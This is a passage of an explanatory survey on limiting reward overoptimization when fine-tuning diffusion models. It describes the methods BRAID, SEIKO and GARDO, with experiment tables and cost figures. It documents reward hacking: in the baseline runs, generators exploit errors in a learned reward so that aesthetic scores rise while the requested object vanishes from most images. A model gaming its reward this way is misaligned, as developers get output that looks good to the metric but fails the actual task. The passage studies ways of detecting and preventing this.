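The KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty limit different kinds of drift. If the ratings cover only photographs, the KL penalty still allows paintings because the base model can make them, but the uncertainty penalty discourages them because the reward model wasn't trained on any. The uncertainty penalty alone might miss images that are invalid in some way the reward model doesn't detect.

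BRAID comes with a guarantee. Suppose the reward model's error is never larger than $g(x)$ for any valid image. Then $\hat r - g$ never exceeds the true reward $r$. Let $J$ be the objective with the true reward and only the KL penalty, and $\hat J$ the objective above. If $\hat p$ maximizes $\hat J$, then for any other model $\pi$

$$J(\hat p) \ge \hat J(\hat p) \ge \hat J(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[g(x)\right]$$

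So BRAID's model falls short of any alternative by at most twice the average uncertainty about that alternative's images. It may miss excellent images of a kind nobody has rated, but it can't be much worse than a model whose images resemble rated ones.

The guarantee fails if $g$ is too small. In the three-feature example, the mean reward is wrong by $s x_3$ while the disagreement is $c|x_2|$, so the bound fails wherever this shared error exceeds the disagreement.

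BRAID has two ways to estimate uncertainty. The bootstrap version trains several reward networks on resampled data and uses the minimum as $\hat r - g$. The other version takes the features $\phi(x)$ from the reward network's last layer and computes

$$g(x) = C\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma + bI)^{-1}\phi(x)}$$

where $\Sigma$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training images, and $C$ and $b$ are constants. If 10,000 training images point in the same direction in feature space as a new image, with features of length 1, its uncertainty is about $C/100$. With $b = 0.1$, an image in a direction that no training image covers has an uncertainty of $3.2C$.

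Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on DNA and RNA sequences and on images. For the sequences, they left the most active examples out of training, the top 5% in one dataset and the top 40% in the other. They used a separate network, trained on other data, as a stand-in for the true reward. By this measure, both versions of BRAID produced sequences with higher rewards than fine-tuning without the uncertainty penalty.

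The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a small reward network trained to predict the LAION aesthetic predictor's scores on 255,490 images. Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned to increase the network's output, with gradients backpropagated through a random number of denoising steps, as in AlignProp. The true reward was the LAION score if LLaVA, a vision-language model, found the requested object in the image, and 0 otherwise.

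The baseline had the same KL penalty as BRAID but no uncertainty penalty. The table shows its results at four checkpoints. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Average true reward | Images without the requested object | LAION score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.79 | 0 of 400 | 5.79 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 | 6.23 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 | 6.87 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 | 7.41 |
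| 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 | 7.27 |

Every image still showed the right object at the second checkpoint, but only 11 did by the fourth. The KL penalty did not prevent this sudden collapse at this strength.

Both versions of BRAID reached higher true rewards than the baseline. Uehara and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for every method using the true reward, so the baseline already had very well-informed early stopping. Uncertainty penalties can therefore improve on early stopping alone.

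However, the result applies to a narrow kind of error. Because the LAION predictor supplied both the training labels and most of the true reward, BRAID reduced the harm from a small network's errors in imitating that predictor, not from the predictor's own differences from human taste. The learned reward also ignored the prompt, so the uncertainty penalty could not directly detect a missing dog. The penalty presumably helped by keeping images close to the rated ones.

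### Optimism when labels are available

SEIKO, introduced in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024), adds the uncertainty $g$ to the predicted reward $\hat r$ instead of subtracting it. It is designed for cases where a developer can keep collecting true ratings but wants to collect as few as possible. In each round, SEIKO generates images, gets their true rewards, retrains $\hat r$ and $g$ on all the ratings so far, and fine-tunes the generator to maximize $\hat r + g$. One KL penalty keeps the generator near the base model, and another keeps it near the previous round's model.

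Suppose the reward model predicts 6 for a familiar kind of image, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 5 for an unfamiliar kind, with an uncertainty of 2. BRAID subtracts the uncertainty, which gives 5.9 and 3, so it makes the familiar kind. SEIKO adds it, which gives 6.1 and 7, so it tries the unfamiliar kind. If the true reward for the unfamiliar kind is 4, SEIKO has used some ratings on worse images, but those ratings make the next reward model more accurate. If the true reward is 7, SEIKO has found a better kind of image that BRAID would have missed. Without new ratings, the same bonus would push the generator toward images for which the reward model's predictions are least reliable.

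The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues explains that SEIKO uses ratings only to train the reward model, so it can make many gradient updates between requests for ratings. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) reports that SEIKO's image experiments used 19,200 ratings in total, and that the version with last-layer uncertainty generally reached higher aesthetic scores than the bootstrap version.

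New ratings can only bring the learned reward closer to the source of those ratings. If they come from the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, they cannot be used to detect images that no longer match the prompt. The final round is also a weak point, because it trains the generator on an optimistic reward and no later round corrects the errors the generator exploits. Using a pessimistic reward in the final round could reduce this risk, though nobody seems to have tested this.

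### Using disagreement to place a KL penalty

GARDO, which is sampling-based, leaves the reward unchanged and uses disagreement to choose the tenth or so of each batch that receives a KL penalty. Let $w(x)$ be the share of images in the batch that $x$ beats on the training reward, and $w_1(x)$ and $w_2(x)$ its shares on two auxiliary models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The uncertainty is

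$$U(x) = w(x) - \frac{w_1(x) + w_2(x)}{2}$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the two auxiliary models has an uncertainty of 0.70. Using ranks avoids comparing scores in different units. The measure doesn't count images that the auxiliary models rank higher than the training reward does.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text accurately. They list PickScore, HPSv3, the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but only the first two were kept out of the training.

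| Model | Steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO, fixed penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

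After 600 steps, GARDO had nearly the same text accuracy as unpenalized training, while its held-out scores and diversity were close to the base model's. After 1,400 steps, all three measures had declined, so GARDO slowed overoptimization without stopping it. In the counting test, the model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for unpenalized GRPO.

He and colleagues also tried training on the auxiliary models directly, with weights of 0.8 for text accuracy and 0.1 for each of the other two. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO, even though this run had no KL penalty. Using extra reward models as checks may therefore reduce the target reward less than training on them directly.

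It is less clear how much the uncertainty measure itself contributes, because He and colleagues' main comparison tests the selective penalty together with periodic resets of the reference model. Penalizing a random tenth of the images instead would be a useful control. GARDO also cannot flag an image if all three reward models fail to detect its faults.

### The cost of extra reward models

With reward gradients, using the mean of $M$ reward models takes a forward and a backward pass through each model. Using the minimum takes $M$ forward passes but only one backward pass. The program can sum the gradients at the pixels before backpropagating through the generator, so the ensemble doesn't require extra backward passes there. DRaFT-LV scores each generated image once as is and twice with added noise, so a mixture of three rewards takes nine reward passes.

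An ensemble's memory use depends on how different its models are. A reward model based on CLIP-H has about a billion parameters, or 2 GB at 16-bit precision, and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model takes about 14 GB. BRAID's image reward is a small network of about 214,000 parameters on top of CLIP, so training four copies on the same CLIP features adds almost no memory. But all four copies miss whatever those features fail to capture, so the ensembles that use the least memory are also the least likely to reveal shared errors.

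Computing PG-OT's frontier takes two hours, about 12% of the training time, and the method lengthens each update from 6.0 to 6.18 seconds. Each check for visible collapse costs $0.015, and together the checks make up 0.4% of the training cost.

Choosing the settings can take more effort. In the sequence experiments, Uehara and colleagues allowed each method 2,400 evaluations of the true reward to choose when to stop and, for one version of BRAID, how strong to make the uncertainty penalty. A computer program can easily supply that many evaluations, but it would be a lot of work for people.

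Methods vary widely in how much target reward they lose. GARDO lost 0.01 in text accuracy after 600 steps. PG-OT beat the base model on HPS 62% of the time, compared with 88% for training on HPS alone, but people preferred PG-OT's images in about three-quarters of comparisons.
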